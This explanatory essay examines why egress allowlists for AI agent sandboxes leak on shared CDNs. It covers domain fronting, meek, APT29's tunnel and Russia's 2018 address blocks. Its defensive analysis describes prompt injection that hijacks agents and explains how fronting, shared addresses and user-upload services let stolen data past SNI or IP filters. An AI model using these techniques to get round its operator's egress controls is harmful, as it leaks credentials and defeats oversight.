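# Why destination allowlists for AI agents leak through shared cloud infrastructure

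## What a destination allowlist checks and what it cannot see

A destination allowlist is a rule that permits network connections only to listed hostnames or IP addresses. Companies have long used such rules on office networks and servers, and operators of AI agents now use them too. An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it run commands, fetch web pages, read files and email, and act on what it finds, sometimes for hours unsupervised. Its code usually runs in a sandbox, an environment that limits access to files and the network, and the allowlist governs egress, the traffic that leaves the sandbox. A coding agent might be allowed to reach only a package registry, one code host and the company's own documentation.

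A destination allowlist works largely as intended when a server belongs to one company and does one job. But many sites sit behind a content delivery network (CDN), a provider whose servers receive and answer web requests for many customers' sites. These customers, called tenants, share the same infrastructure, so the name or address that a filter checks may not identify who receives the data.

### Why operators restrict egress

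The main worry is prompt injection, in which text planted in material an agent reads makes it follow an outsider's instructions. A language model receives its user's request and the web page it has just fetched as one run of text, and nothing in that text reliably marks which instructions come from the user. So anyone who can write to a page, a bug report or an inbox that the agent reads can try to give it orders. If the agent can also read passwords or source code and connect to outside servers, an outsider can try to make it send them out.

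*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models across 41 scenarios. They succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts. Every model was hijacked at least some of the time, with success rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models have newer successors, so these figures are dated. But even a 0.5% rate is worrying for an operator, because an attacker can try again. If attempts were fully independent, which they aren't, 200 of them at 0.5% would give about a 63% chance of at least one success.

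The outsider can also be a legitimate company. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that, as an anti-abuse measure, Alibaba Cloud had been sending AI agents prompts that sought local data and operating instructions. In December 2026 the company said it would stop. An operator might have approved the domains of such a large cloud provider.

An allowlist is attractive because it doesn't depend on the model resisting prompt injection. The security firm PromptArmor argues in *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) that if an injection succeeds but the agent can't send traffic to a domain the attacker controls, the theft will probably fail. NVIDIA's red team, which attacks the company's own systems to test them, says that blocking outbound traffic except to known-good locations is one of the controls it considers mandatory for agents.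 Its two reasons are to prevent data theft and to prevent remote access, in which a connection that starts inside the sandbox carries an attacker's commands back in.

Both arguments assume that the filter can tell a connection to an attacker from a connection to an approved site.

### The path of one request

Suppose an operator has approved shop.example, a retailer that uses a CDN. The same CDN serves forum.example, an unrelated customer unknown to the operator. The agent requests a product page from shop.example over HTTPS, the encrypted form of HTTP, and a filter at the sandbox boundary inspects the outgoing connection.

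The agent's client software first needs a network address, so it asks a DNS resolver, a service that translates hostnames into IP addresses. *Measuring CDNs susceptible to Domain Fronting* (Subramani, Perdisci and Skafidas, 2023) describes how a CDN may assign a site that joins it a subdomain of a domain the CDN owns. The site can then publish a DNS alias that points there. The retailer supplies the alias, and the CDN supplies the address it leads to, say 192.0.2.10. Whoever runs the resolver can read the query, and so can anyone on the path if it travels unencrypted. The query shows that some software looked up shop.example, but nothing links that lookup to the connection that follows.

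The client then opens a connection to 192.0.2.10. Every router on the way reads this address to deliver the packets, so a false address would send them somewhere else. This makes the address the hardest to fake of the values the client sends, but it is also the least informative because it identifies only the CDN. According to Fastly's documentation page *Host*, the company runs many customers' services on the same set of IP addresses. The main exception is customers who have bought dedicated addresses and tied them to one service.

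DNS servers have long been able to give several hostnames the same address. IBM's *Virtual hosting* describes the problem this caused in HTTP/1.0, an early version of the protocol. The client used the hostname to find the address but didn't send the hostname to the server, so a server with several sites at one address had trouble working out which one the client wanted. HTTP/1.1 solved this by having the client include the hostname in the request.

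Encryption brought the same problem back during connection setup. Cloudflare's *What is SNI?* explains that on plain HTTP, the client names the site as soon as the connection opens. On HTTPS, the client must first set up TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections, which starts with a handshake that observers can partly read. During the handshake, the server has to present a certificate for the right site, but it hasn't yet received a request naming one.

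Server Name Indication (SNI) is a field in the first message of the TLS handshake in which the client states a hostname. *Transport Layer Security (TLS) Extensions* (Eastlake, 2011) defines its content as the server's hostname "as understood by the client". The server may use the name to choose a certificate and to guide other parts of its security policy. If the server doesn't recognise the name, it should either end the handshake or continue it.

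The client supplies the SNI, and anyone on the path can normally read it, unless the client encrypts it with a newer extension called Encrypted Client Hello. The SNI suits filters well because it is a hostname, which is what operators want to write in their lists, and reading it takes no decryption. Microsoft's Azure Firewall filters HTTPS traffic by the SNI and blocks connections that lack one, as Hiyama, a Microsoft employee, explains in *Understanding HTTP host header and SNI* (2023). But the SNI proves only that the client wrote that name in that field.

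The server answers with its certificate, in which a certificate authority vouches that the holder of a particular key controls particular hostnames. TLS 1.3, the current version, encrypts the certificate in transit; earlier versions left it readable. This step gives the client cryptographic proof that the machine at the other end has authority to answer for shop.example. Eastlake left it to the client application to check for a mismatch between the name it requested and the certificate it received, and to decide whether to continue. That design is sensible for a shopper worried about impostors, but it does much less for an operator worried about the agent, because the operator would be relying on the software it distrusts to do the checking.

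A certificate also doesn't determine which site later requests will be for, because it can cover several hostnames. *HTTP Server Secondary Cert Auth* (2026), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, describes how HTTP/2 and HTTP/3, the two newest versions of the protocol, let a client reuse an open connection for a second site if the certificate covers that site too. A connection with a single SNI can therefore legitimately carry requests for more than one hostname.

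The client then sends the request itself inside the encrypted connection. The request includes the Host header, which the client also supplies and which gives the hostname of the site it is asking for. HTTP/2 and HTTP/3 sometimes use a differently named field for this. The edge server, the CDN machine that accepted the connection, can read the hostname because the encryption ends there. The filter can't, unless the operator has set up TLS termination, in which an intermediate proxy decrypts the connection, reads the request and re-encrypts it.

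Last, the edge server looks up that hostname among the CDN's customers and finds the retailer. If it has a stored copy of the page, it returns that copy. Otherwise, as Subramani and colleagues describe, it forwards the request to the customer's own server, called the origin server, and passes the response back. The request to the origin server travels over a separate connection that starts at the CDN, so the filter isn't on its path and gets no information about it.

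### Why shared servers go by the Host header

The edge server relies on a field inside the request, even though the client has already given a hostname in the handshake, for sound engineering reasons. The client sends the SNI once per connection but sends the Host header (or its equivalent) with every request, and a reused connection can carry requests for different sites. SNI is also optional under Eastlake's standard, and plain HTTP has no handshake to put it in. *RFC 9110*, the IETF's 2022 standard for HTTP, requires clients to send the hostname in the request and describes it as "an application-level routing mechanism". Many origin servers also depend on it. According to Fastly's documentation, some storage and hosting services behind a CDN need a specific Host value to return the right content.

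Hiyama notes that when someone types an address into an ordinary browser such as Edge or Chrome, the browser uses the same hostname from the URL for the DNS lookup, the SNI and the Host header. A filter that reads the SNI therefore identifies the destination correctly for most legitimate traffic, which probably largely explains why such filters are so common. But other client software can set the three values separately, and an agent that writes and runs its own code doesn't need a browser.

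In domain fronting, a client deliberately names one domain in the DNS query and the SNI and another in the encrypted Host header, so an observer sees only the first. *Blocking-resistant communication through domain fronting* (Fifield, Lan and colleagues, 2015) described it as a way around censorship. It can work only if the same CDN serves both domains.

In the example, the filter would read shop.example in both the lookup and the handshake and allow the connection. If the edge server then followed the Host header without comparing it with the name in the handshake, forum.example would get the request. Subramani and colleagues point out that company networks commonly monitor DNS and SNI to catch malicious traffic, but neither check blocks such a request because both values show a legitimate domain.

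An operator is still better placed than a censor to stop domain fronting. Fifield and colleagues argued that a censor who can't tell fronted traffic from ordinary traffic must either let it all through or block a whole domain, which hurts everyone who uses that domain for something else. A censor typically permits most of the web, so a huge number of domains could serve as fronts. An agent's operator might permit a dozen names, and fronting is a danger only if one of them shares a CDN with a site the attacker controls. The operator can drop that name and lose access to only one site. But a popular CDN accepts nearly anyone as a customer, so if a listed name is on one, the attacker can often get a site on the same CDN by signing up.

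The standards do address mismatched names. Eastlake advised clients not to set one name in the handshake and then request a different one in the application protocol, and required any server application that relies on the two names matching to check that they do. *RFC 9110* warns that a mismatch may be an attempt to get past a security filter, unless the request comes from a trusted gateway. With the same exception, it requires an origin server to reject a request for an HTTPS site unless the connection has a certificate valid for that site. The server refuses such a request with a 421 Misdirected Request response.

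These duties fall on servers and clients, and the operator's filter sits in the network between them, which has no part in the checks. An allowlist that reads the SNI therefore depends on a check by a CDN with which the operator may have no contract. Even the certificate rule leaves a gap, because a certificate that lists several sites is valid for all of them.

Reading the Host header alone would not be enough either. *RFC 9110* warns about interception proxies, which sit in the path and handle requests on the client's behalf. Such a proxy is particularly vulnerable if it uses the stated hostname to direct requests to internal servers, or to index copies in a shared cache, without first verifying that the connection was going to a valid address for that host. The client supplies the hostname wherever it appears, so something has to check it against where the traffic actually goes.

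### Four meanings of "destination"

The example has at least four possible destinations, although people who write allowlists tend to speak as though there were only one. A rule about one of them may imply very little about the others.

The simplest thing an allowlist can check is the destination IP address. A rule that permits 192.0.2.10 reliably limits which machines can receive packets from the sandbox, because the network delivers packets by address. On a CDN, though, those machines belong to the provider, so the rule allows traffic to shop.example, forum.example and every other site served from that address.

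Most operators think of a destination as a hostname, but a request contains a hostname in as many as three places (the lookup, the SNI and the Host header), and a rule restricts only the copy that the filter reads. Hiyama recommends thinking about the three separately because reverse proxies, which accept requests on behalf of servers behind them, often need different names on each leg of the journey, and people get confused. The advice is also good for anyone who writes a filter. PromptArmor warns against using a pattern that approves every subdomain of a cloud provider's domain in order to reach one resource there, since any customer of the provider, including an attacker, can register a name that fits the pattern. The filter would then let data through to the attacker while working as configured.

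On a shared server, the Host header normally determines the tenant, which is the customer whose service handles the request. The operator can restrict the agent to approved tenants by terminating TLS and comparing the Host header with the allowlist. The CDN can do so indirectly by refusing requests whose Host header doesn't match the SNI, so that the name the filter read also selects the tenant.

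A destination allowlist also does not check who finally receives the data, which may be someone other than the tenant. Suppose shop.example, an approved tenant, publishes customer reviews, and a planted instruction leads the agent to post a password as a review. The lookup, the SNI, the certificate and the Host header all correctly name shop.example, but an outsider reads the password on the product page. PromptArmor describes real services with this property, such as package registries where anyone with a free account can publish. Its guide also covers services that accept uploads under an API key, a credential that identifies an account. If the planted text supplies the attacker's key, the approved service files the data in the attacker's account. Comparing hostnames would not catch either case, because every hostname is correct.

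A single allowlist entry can sometimes restrict the machine, name, tenant and recipient all at once. This is true of a company's internal documentation server if nobody else uses its address and outsiders can't read what visitors submit. Elsewhere the four may not match, for different reasons. Tenants share addresses, clients can give one name to the filter and another to the server, and many approved services are designed to pass on what their users upload. Fixing one of these problems may not fix the others. Dedicated addresses, for instance, would not solve the problem with the product review.

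So any egress rule, whether a national censor or a coding agent's vendor wrote it, should be judged by whether it bounds the address, the hostname, the tenant or the final recipient. The text of the rule doesn't always settle this. A filter that reads the SNI also bounds the tenant if the CDN refuses mismatched names, but it stops doing so if the CDN starts to accept them, even if the operator changes nothing.

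## meek: Tor traffic carried behind permitted names

meek is a program that disguises connections to Tor, an anonymity network that passes its users' traffic through a series of volunteer-run relays. To a network filter, the connections appear to go to a permitted website. David Fifield, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, announced meek in January 2014 and ran much of its infrastructure for the next three years. It is probably the best-documented case of domain fronting, because he published its user counts, bills and breakdowns as he went. Most of its users presumably wanted to get past national firewalls. A Russian intrusion group also used it, to keep remote access to computers inside its victims' networks.

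A censor who wants to keep people off Tor can block the addresses of its relays. Users then need a proxy with an unblocked address, which Tor calls a bridge. But the censor then looks for the proxies, as Fifield (2017) points out in *Threat modeling and circumvention of Internet censorship*. Anyone who gives bridge addresses to the public risks giving them to the censor too. Domain fronting avoids this problem because it needs no secret. A censor who knows the bridge's address, and knows that some of the traffic to the provider is circumvention, may still have trouble picking that traffic out.

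### How meek carries a data stream

The Tor software on the user's computer produces a continuous stream of encrypted data. The meek client cuts the stream into pieces of up to a few kilobytes and sends each in the body of a web request. Each request is fronted, so an observer sees only a permitted name, the front domain, while the Host header contains the name of meek's own service at the same provider. The provider forwards the request to the bridge, where a second program rebuilds the stream from the pieces. The Tor software at both ends works as it would over an ordinary connection.

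HTTP/1.1 gives a server no way to send data that the client hasn't asked for, so the bridge stores data for the user until the next request arrives, then sends it in the response. A client with nothing to send must keep sending empty requests to collect any waiting data. Many users' requests reach the bridge through the same provider, so each client picks a random session identifier and includes it in every request. Fifield tried several times to design a protocol that could handle requests arriving out of order, until another developer advised him to build the simplest thing that could work. He settled on having the client wait for each response before sending the next request, which must slow transfers somewhat.

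Fronting by itself reaches only other sites on the same CDN. meek's bridge, which sits behind a customer account at the CDN, is a general-purpose proxy that can forward traffic to any address on the internet. If forum.example in the earlier example led to a relay like meek's, a rule permitting shop.example could in effect permit every destination.

Fifield and colleagues looked for web services that were hard to block and would carry fronted connections. CDNs were the obvious candidates, but application hosting also works, because a customer can upload a small program that forwards requests much as a CDN would. According to the Tor Project's wiki, the developers tested candidate services mostly by hand. meek ran on one hosting service, Google App Engine, and on Amazon's and Microsoft's CDNs. Subramani and colleagues report that Google and Amazon disabled domain fronting in 2018 and Microsoft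 in 2022.

meek also hid the user from the bridge, though nobody had planned that. The bridge received every connection from one of the provider's servers and recorded that server's address as the user's. Since App Engine's servers were in the United States, Tor's statistics counted everyone who came through Google as American. By the end of 2015 meek accounted for about 20% of all bridge users, enough to distort Tor's figures for whole countries, and Fifield wrote a patch that passed the real address along. Until then, only the provider had both the user's address and the name of the service the user was reaching.

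### Users, speed and cost

Fifield named domain fronting but didn't invent it. GoAgent, a tool popular with some users in China, had used a similar technique on App Engine since about 2012, though it omitted the SNI instead of sending a false one. In 2013 Fifield used fronting in an earlier circumvention system, but only to give clients a hard-to-block way to register their addresses. Some months later he realized that the same channel could carry all of a user's traffic. He and two co-authors first submitted a paper in 2014, but the conference rejected it, and one reviewer said the technique was already well known.

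The version published in 2015 added co-authors from Lantern and Psiphon, two other circumvention systems. Psiphon's developers had built their own version of meek after reading Fifield's mailing-list posts. The paper reports several months of experience in Tor, Lantern and Psiphon, whose fronted connections by then together served "thousands of users daily" and moved "many terabytes per month". Fifield's later history gives the Tor figures separately, with estimates of how many people were using meek at once and what the providers charged.

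| Period | Simultaneous users | Provider fees for one month |
|---|---|---|
| October 2014, first stable release | 50, rising to 500 within a week | $171 |
| Early 2015 | about 2,000 | $1,506 (March) |
| May 2015, after a speed fix | about 6,000 | $1,768 |
| January 2016, after higher speed limits | about 10,000, with a brief peak near 15,000 | $2,682 |

The speed fix shows how much user numbers depended on engineering. Fifield's component on Microsoft's service had opened a new encrypted connection to the bridge for every request, which overloaded the bridge's processor. After he made it reuse connections, the total number of users tripled in two weeks.

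Google was contributing $500 a month, but by February 2015 the App Engine bill alone was $651. To limit costs, the operators slowed the Google and Amazon bridges from May so that fewer people would use them, and they slowed the Microsoft bridge when a research grant ran out in the autumn. Fifield puts the limits at about 1 megabyte per second until January 2016 and about 3 megabytes per second after that.

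Users seem to have taken nearly all the capacity on offer. *Summary of meek's costs, September 2015*, one of Fifield's regular reports, says Google carried 2,871 gigabytes in a month. That averages about 1.1 megabytes per second, roughly the limit. *Summary of meek's costs, March 2016* gives 6,114 gigabytes under the higher limit, or about 2.3 megabytes per second. The user counts for this period therefore probably reflect meek's budget as much as demand for it.

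The bill for March 2016 was about 25 cents per simultaneous user. Although that is cheap for one person, the total was expensive for a volunteer project, whose recorded fees had passed $52,000 by early 2017.

The cost that held back mass circumvention would not deter someone stealing credentials. Those bills come from people browsing the web and downloading large files, while a password or an API key is far smaller than a kilobyte. In the mailing-list thread *Summary of meek's costs, April 2015*, a participant put bandwidth at 10 to 20 cents per gigabyte and noted that it would take a million one-kilobyte exchanges to use a gigabyte. Some providers also charged for each request.

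### What a block costs the censor

Fifield treats a censor as a classifier that sorts traffic into what to allow and what to block, and that is harmed by mistakes in both directions. Circumvention researchers use the term "collateral damage" for the harm a censor suffers by accidentally blocking something useful, such as public anger or lost work. The code host GitHub distributes circumvention software, but China has never blocked it for more than a few days. Fifield says the usual explanation is that programmers there can't do their jobs without it.

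Domain fronting relies on the censor having to allow or block a whole domain. If the domain is so valuable that blocking it would do the censor more harm than the circumvention does, the censor will put up with the circumvention. Fifield thinks the right question about any such system is "what does it cost to block?", and he doesn't claim that fronting is impossible to block.

The first real test came in June 2014, when China blocked all Google services before meek had reached Tor's ordinary users. Fifield had believed that no censor could sustain such a block for long, "and that belief was wrong". He doubts that meek had anything to do with the block and thinks Google's move to encrypted web search was a more likely cause. The block still counts against the argument, because a censor who has already given up a valuable name for some other reason loses nothing more by stopping the traffic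 hidden behind it.

Later events fit the theory better. In January 2016 China blocked the IP address of one of Microsoft's edge servers, possibly because of meek, which made thousands of unrelated names unreachable. The block lasted about four days and ended when the server moved to a new address. Fifield knew of no other case like it. When China disrupted several other circumvention protocols in October 2017, meek kept working and its users there roughly doubled. The only national block of meek he knew of was in Kazakhstan, from October 2016 or earlier. His evidence for it was an anonymous collaborator's reports, which he hadn't confirmed.

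It is hard to know how much to conclude from this record. Fifield observes that even a badly broken system will get past most censors while hardly anyone uses it, and ten thousand simultaneous users worldwide may have been too few to concern most governments. The record could mean that blocking would have caused too much collateral damage, but it fits about as well with few censors having tried.

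The argument also depends on fronted traffic being indistinguishable from ordinary traffic, which meek's designers knew was a shaky assumption. Programs compose their TLS handshakes differently, which gives each a recognisable fingerprint, and China had used Tor's fingerprint to detect it as early as 2011. To avoid this, meek sent its requests through a hidden copy of a real browser. The 2015 paper also includes an initial study of what packet sizes and timing might reveal. Later that year, another group built a detector for meek based on timing and how random the data looked. They also found that some previously proposed detection methods would have flagged far too much innocent traffic.

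Firewall makers found a simpler way to block meek. In 2016 a Tor user reported that a Cyberoam product had begun to block it. Fifield's tests showed that the product blocked a connection only when the SNI contained one of meek's three front domains and the handshake had the fingerprint of Firefox 38, the browser version meek was imitating. Blocking on either feature alone would have affected many people who weren't using meek, but combining them affected few, since Firefox 38 was a year old and made up only 0.38% of desktop browsers. Two months later, a FortiGuard firewall did much the same with a newer Firefox version. Fifield admits he had not thought of combining the two signals.

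This weakens the collateral-damage argument more than the statistical detectors do. The argument is that a censor must block the whole front domain to block meek. But when the blocking rule is precise enough, as it is in these firewalls, the only other people cut off are a few with an old browser.

The other weak point is the provider, which can end the arrangement at any time. Cloudflare did this to Lantern in 2015 by requiring the SNI and the Host header to match. Google changed its terms that year. The new terms seemed to forbid meek, and Google never answered when Fifield asked whether they did. Administrative problems also left users of the Amazon bridge without service for over a month, after its certificate expired and its identity then changed by accident. The technique has nevertheless remained in use beyond meek's original providers. Subramani and colleagues found it working on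 22 of the 30 CDNs they tested in 2023, and Unredacted's *New Tor bridge types for Operation Envoy* (2024) announced a new volunteer-run meek bridge and called such bridges crucial in several countries.

### APT29's use of the same tunnel

On May 13, 2016, Google suspended the App Engine project that carried meek's traffic, citing an unspecified violation of its terms. Fifield enquired but got no reply. A month later he learned through an unofficial channel that somebody had been using meek to control hijacked computers. They had used the free service he ran for the public instead of setting up their own account with Google.

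The security firm Mandiant describes APT29, also known as Cozy Bear, as a Russian state group. In its report *APT29 Domain Fronting With TOR*, Dunwoody (2017) writes that the group had been using domain fronting for at least two years. It therefore started no later than early 2015, a few months after meek's first stable release and before the 2015 paper appeared. Dunwoody stresses how little effort this took. The group used published software, which saved development work and made the tool hard to trace to the group.

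The group installed Tor and meek on a computer it had already broken into. It then set up a Tor hidden service, an address reachable only through the Tor network, and linked it to the computer's Windows services for remote login and file sharing. The attackers could then log in from anywhere. A rule against incoming connections would not have helped, because the company's network carried only outbound requests that appeared to go to Google, at an address Google owned. NVIDIA's red team wants egress rules to prevent this kind of remote access.

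Dunwoody says this traffic is extremely difficult to distinguish from legitimate connections. But the attackers left plenty of evidence on the computer itself. They had added program files, a configuration file and a new Windows service that posed as Google's updater, and had changed the remote login settings. Dunwoody concludes that network monitoring can detect such a tunnel if it has enough visibility into TLS, but that defenders facing a group this capable also need to monitor the machines.

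Google's suspension removed the shared relay that ordinary meek users had been using to route traffic through Google, so they moved to Amazon and Microsoft. Dunwoody notes that attackers could switch too, since another relay at Google or on another CDN would work equally well. Blocking only the known relay would have gained a defender very little, and the relay's name appeared only inside the encryption.

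Domain fronting is now a standard item in defenders' reference material. MITRE, an American nonprofit, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of methods that attackers have used. MITRE ATT&CK's *meek* (2018) lists the program as a tool and links it to APT29. MITRE ATT&CK's *Proxy* (2020) covers domain fronting as a way to hide traffic behind an intermediary. It also links domain fronting to one malware program and to Cobalt Strike and Mythic, two frameworks for controlling compromised computers. An entry in the catalogue does not show how common a method is.

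The only mitigation the catalogue lists is inspecting decrypted traffic. For detection, it recommends looking for an SNI that doesn't match the Host header. It also describes a variant with a blank SNI, which may get past a provider's check if that check ignores blanks. A defender's comparison should therefore treat a blank SNI as a mismatch.

### The censor and the owner of the machine

The collateral-damage argument assumes Fifield's basic model, in which the censor controls the whole network inside a border and can read, alter or block anything on it. But the user's computer is "trustworthy and not controlled by the censor". The user wants meek to work, has installed it on purpose and will update it when it breaks.

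Fifield mentions company and university networks as a variant, where all traffic leaves through one gateway. He notes that their operators may differ from national censors in how much accidental blocking they will tolerate and how much computation they can do per connection. Both differences can favour the defender. A larger difference is that a company usually owns the computers as well as the gateway, and the operator of an AI agent nearly always controls the sandbox.

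The owner of a machine can install its own certificate authority there, so that programs accept certificates issued by the owner's proxy. This makes it practical for the proxy to terminate TLS and check the Host header. If APT29's traffic had passed through such a proxy, the request bodies would still have been unreadable, because Tor encrypts its data separately, but the Host header would have named meek's relay on a connection supposedly going to Google. A censor can attempt the same thing only by getting a whole population to install its certificate.

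The proxy handles every password and document in readable form, so it becomes a target for attackers, and some programs refuse to work with a substitute certificate. A company with thousands of varied laptops may reasonably decide to exempt some traffic from inspection. An agent's operator has an easier job because a sandbox usually has one purpose and the operator can build it to work with the proxy.

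The owner can also decide which programs run. On an office laptop, a rule against unapproved software might have stopped APT29 from installing Tor. Such a rule works less well for a coding agent, whose job is to write and run new programs. Some of MITRE's detection advice has the same problem. It treats command-line download tools and custom programs as suspicious when they make connections with mismatched names. Such programs produce much of the ordinary traffic in an agent's sandbox, so the operator can infer almost nothing from their presence and has to base alerts on the mismatch itself.

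An attacker with full system privileges may also be able to switch off or deceive monitoring software on the same computer. In the APT29 case, the attackers could open a Windows command prompt with those privileges. An operator worried about a hijacked agent should therefore put the checks outside the sandbox, where the agent's code can't change them.

An operator who drops a name from the list loses only one site, but losing a package registry or a code host might make a coding agent nearly useless, for the same reason that blocking GitHub hurts Chinese programmers. The operator can often provide a substitute, such as an internal copy of the packages the agent needs, while a government can't easily replace everything its citizens use.

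These advantages help only if the operator uses them. APT29's tunnel still looked like visits to Google, even though the victims presumably owned the computers it broke into. An operator who filters an agent's traffic by SNI alone, without looking inside the requests or at the sandbox, has little more information than a national censor.

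## Russia's 2018 address blocks: why an IP address does not identify a customer

An operator who filters by IP address alone has even less information, because on shared infrastructure the address identifies only the provider. Russia's communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, ran into this problem in April 2018 when it tried to block the messaging app Telegram nationwide by IP address. The blocks cut off many unrelated businesses, while Telegram stayed widely available.

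### Two weeks in April

A Moscow court ordered Telegram blocked after the company refused to give its encryption keys to the security services. According to Meduza's *Russia's federal censor blocks millions of IP addresses in crackdown on Telegram* (2018), the regulator, Roskomnadzor, began by blocking Telegram's own addresses. Telegram got around this by using Amazon's cloud, so Roskomnadzor blocked hundreds of thousands of Amazon addresses, and later more than a million of Google's. A cloud customer can get a server with a new address within minutes, so Telegram could keep changing addresses. By April 17, the blocklist had almost 16 million addresses.

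Other counts from that month are similar. The network security firm Qrator Labs put the figure at more than 15 million, according to Fortune's *How Telegram Is Trying to Dodge Russia’s Service Ban* (2018). By April 26 the total was almost 18 million, according to The Moscow Times' *Amazon, Google Still Uncooperative in Telegram Ban, Says Russian Regulator* (2018). IPv4, the older of the internet's two addressing systems, has about 4.3 billion addresses, so 16 million is roughly one in 270.

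The numbers rose so fast because the regulator was blocking whole networks. Its head, Alexander Zharov, told a Russian newspaper that it had blocked 18 networks used by Amazon and Google. He admitted that some of these networks had over half a million addresses used by unrelated "law-abiding companies" (Vasilyeva and Ebel, 2018, *Russia takes heavy hand to internet to block messaging app*). Businesses including online language schools and car dealerships said their services were down.

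Meduza's *The damage done* (2018) lists dozens of disrupted services. A Moscow cinema had trouble selling tickets online, and some dental scanners stopped working because they couldn't reach the cloud servers that checked their licences. Electronic payments failed in some shops and cafes. The association of motor insurers sold about a quarter of its usual number of policies on April 23, and blamed the loss of reCAPTCHA, a Google service that its website relied on to keep out bots. In Human Rights Watch's *Russia’s Internet War and its Collateral Damage* (2018), a Moscow resident describes failing to reach Amazon's shop, Google Search and an airline's check-in page in one weekend.

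Roskomnadzor denied that its blocks had caused the outages, and Meduza couldn't verify the cause of each one. Some probably had other causes. A supermarket chain on the list blamed its data provider. But the outages began after the blocks, and Zharov had admitted that the blocked networks contained other companies' addresses, so the denial isn't convincing for the list as a whole.

The ban lasted two years. *In memoriam* (Pigman, 2020) reports that the regulator, Roskomnadzor, cut its blocklist to about 650,000 addresses, while Telegram's Russian audience grew from around 15 million to 30 million. When Roskomnadzor lifted the ban in June 2020, it cited the "stated readiness to counter terrorism and extremism" of Telegram's founder, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia ‘Unblocks’ Telegram Messenger in Surprise Reversal* (2020). Pigman suggests that a bill in parliament to end the ban may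 have forced the decision. In February 2026, Roskomnadzor confirmed that it was slowing Telegram nationwide.

Russia accepted the collateral damage of its 2018 blocks for several weeks and then largely retreated. The retreat fits Fifield's argument that such damage deters censors, although the regulator could also see by then that the blocks weren't working.

### Blocking and permitting a shared address

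Roskomnadzor used a blocklist, while an agent's operator uses an allowlist, but both kinds of list fail if an address doesn't identify a single customer. If shop.example and forum.example share 192.0.2.10, allowing that address for the shop also allows the forum, and blocking it to stop the forum also blocks the shop.

This leak works without domain fronting. A client that connects to the permitted address can give forum.example in both the SNI and the Host header. Because the names match, a CDN's check for mismatches doesn't stop the request. A provider's ban on fronting can therefore protect an operator whose filter reads the SNI, but not one whose filter reads only addresses.

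The two errors also differ in how soon anyone notices them. Russian businesses complained within days because their customers couldn't reach them. When a rule admits too many sites, everything the operator wanted still works, so nobody complains. An address list could leak for years, and the operator might take the lack of complaints as a sign that the list was right.

Blocking shared addresses keeps cutting off unrelated sites, even though the damage is visible. In 2022 Austrian courts ordered internet providers to block the addresses of several websites. The addresses belonged to Cloudflare, and people in Austria lost access to thousands of unrelated sites, as Habib, Singanamalla and colleagues recount in *On IP Addresses as Identifiers of Internet Users and Services*. In April 2025 network engineers discussed a similar case in the NANOG mailing-list thread *ISPs in Spain are blocking CDN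 IP ranges to tackle soccer piracy*.

### How many sites share an address

Habib and colleagues also used a decade of records from OpenINTEL, a public archive of DNS data, to count how many .com, .net and .org domains led to each IPv4 address. In February 2025, about 0.2% of those domains had an address to themselves. The most crowded address that served live sites, at the website builder Squarespace, had nearly 9.8 million domains.

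Parked domains, which someone has registered but isn't using, can inflate such counts. A single address once held over 43 million domains, and the researchers found that it served parked ones. But after they excluded addresses that hosted only parked domains, 50 addresses still accounted for 48% of all domains. The concentration has also grown every year. The share of addresses needed to cover 80% of domains fell from 0.9% in 2015 to 0.2% in 2024. One author works at Cloudflare, which has an interest in discouraging address blocks, but these figures come from DNS data that Cloudflare doesn't control.

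An allowlist mostly contains well-known services, which are somewhat more likely to have their own address. About 9% of the million most popular domains had one, as did 19% of the top 100. Some of the sharing among the most popular domains is presumably between domains owned by the same company, but an operator should still expect a popular site to share its address.

Most addresses can host a single site even when nearly every site shares an address. If nine addresses host one site each and a tenth hosts a million, then 90% of the addresses have a single site, but almost all the sites are on the tenth. An older study, *The Web is Still Small After More Than a Decade* (2020), found that 61% of the IPv4 addresses in one dataset hosted a single domain. That figure is a share of addresses, while an operator needs to know whether a particular site shares its address. The two measures also differ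 in Habib and colleagues' data, where 16% of addresses hosted only one domain.

Ordinarily, a DNS server looks up a hostname in a table and returns one or more of the addresses assigned to it. To test how far address sharing can go, Cloudflare engineers and several academics replaced the table with a policy that ignored the hostname (Fayed, Bauer and colleagues, 2021, *The Ties that un-Bind*). If a query arrived at one of the chosen locations and concerned a customer with a certain type of account, the server returned an address picked at random from a common pool, with a new pick for each query. The edge servers accepted connections on every address in the pool and used the SNI and the Host header to tell the sites apart.

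The system served live traffic for more than 20 million hostnames from July 2020. Its pool had 4,096 addresses at first and 256 from January 2021. That June, one medium-sized data centre began serving all of those hostnames from a single address. The engineers found no loss of performance at any stage. Cloudflare's other data centres were using 18 blocks of 4,096 addresses, about 74,000 in total, for the same hostnames, so most of those addresses weren't technically necessary.

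*The Internet Runs on Names* (Huston and Zhang, 2026) argues that DNS names now identify services across the internet, and that IP addresses have become short-lived labels for routing packets.

The newer addressing system, IPv6, has enough addresses to give every site its own, and one engineer in the NANOG thread proposed that CDNs do that. Ahmad, Polychronakis and colleagues (2026), in *More Space, Less Privacy?*, found an average of about 66 domains per IPv6 address at Google, 59 at Fastly and 12 at Cloudflare, but only 1.1 at Amazon. These are averages over the sites in their sample, so some addresses will have far more. Fayed and colleagues see no good reason not to put everything on one IPv6 address too, and Habib and colleagues expect large providers to keep reassigning addresses under IPv6. An operator who moves an address list to IPv6 may therefore get a more precise list for some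 sites but have much the same problem with others.

### Hostname rules enforced as address lists

Many firewalls accept hostnames because few operators want to type in addresses by hand. Some check each connection for the hostname, usually in the SNI. Others look up the hostname in DNS, check connections against the addresses returned, and repeat the lookup periodically. With these DNS-based firewalls, the administrator sees shop.example, but the firewall enforces "permit 192.0.2.10".

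A rule that relies on stored addresses leaks like any other address rule, and the hostname on the screen makes this easy to overlook.

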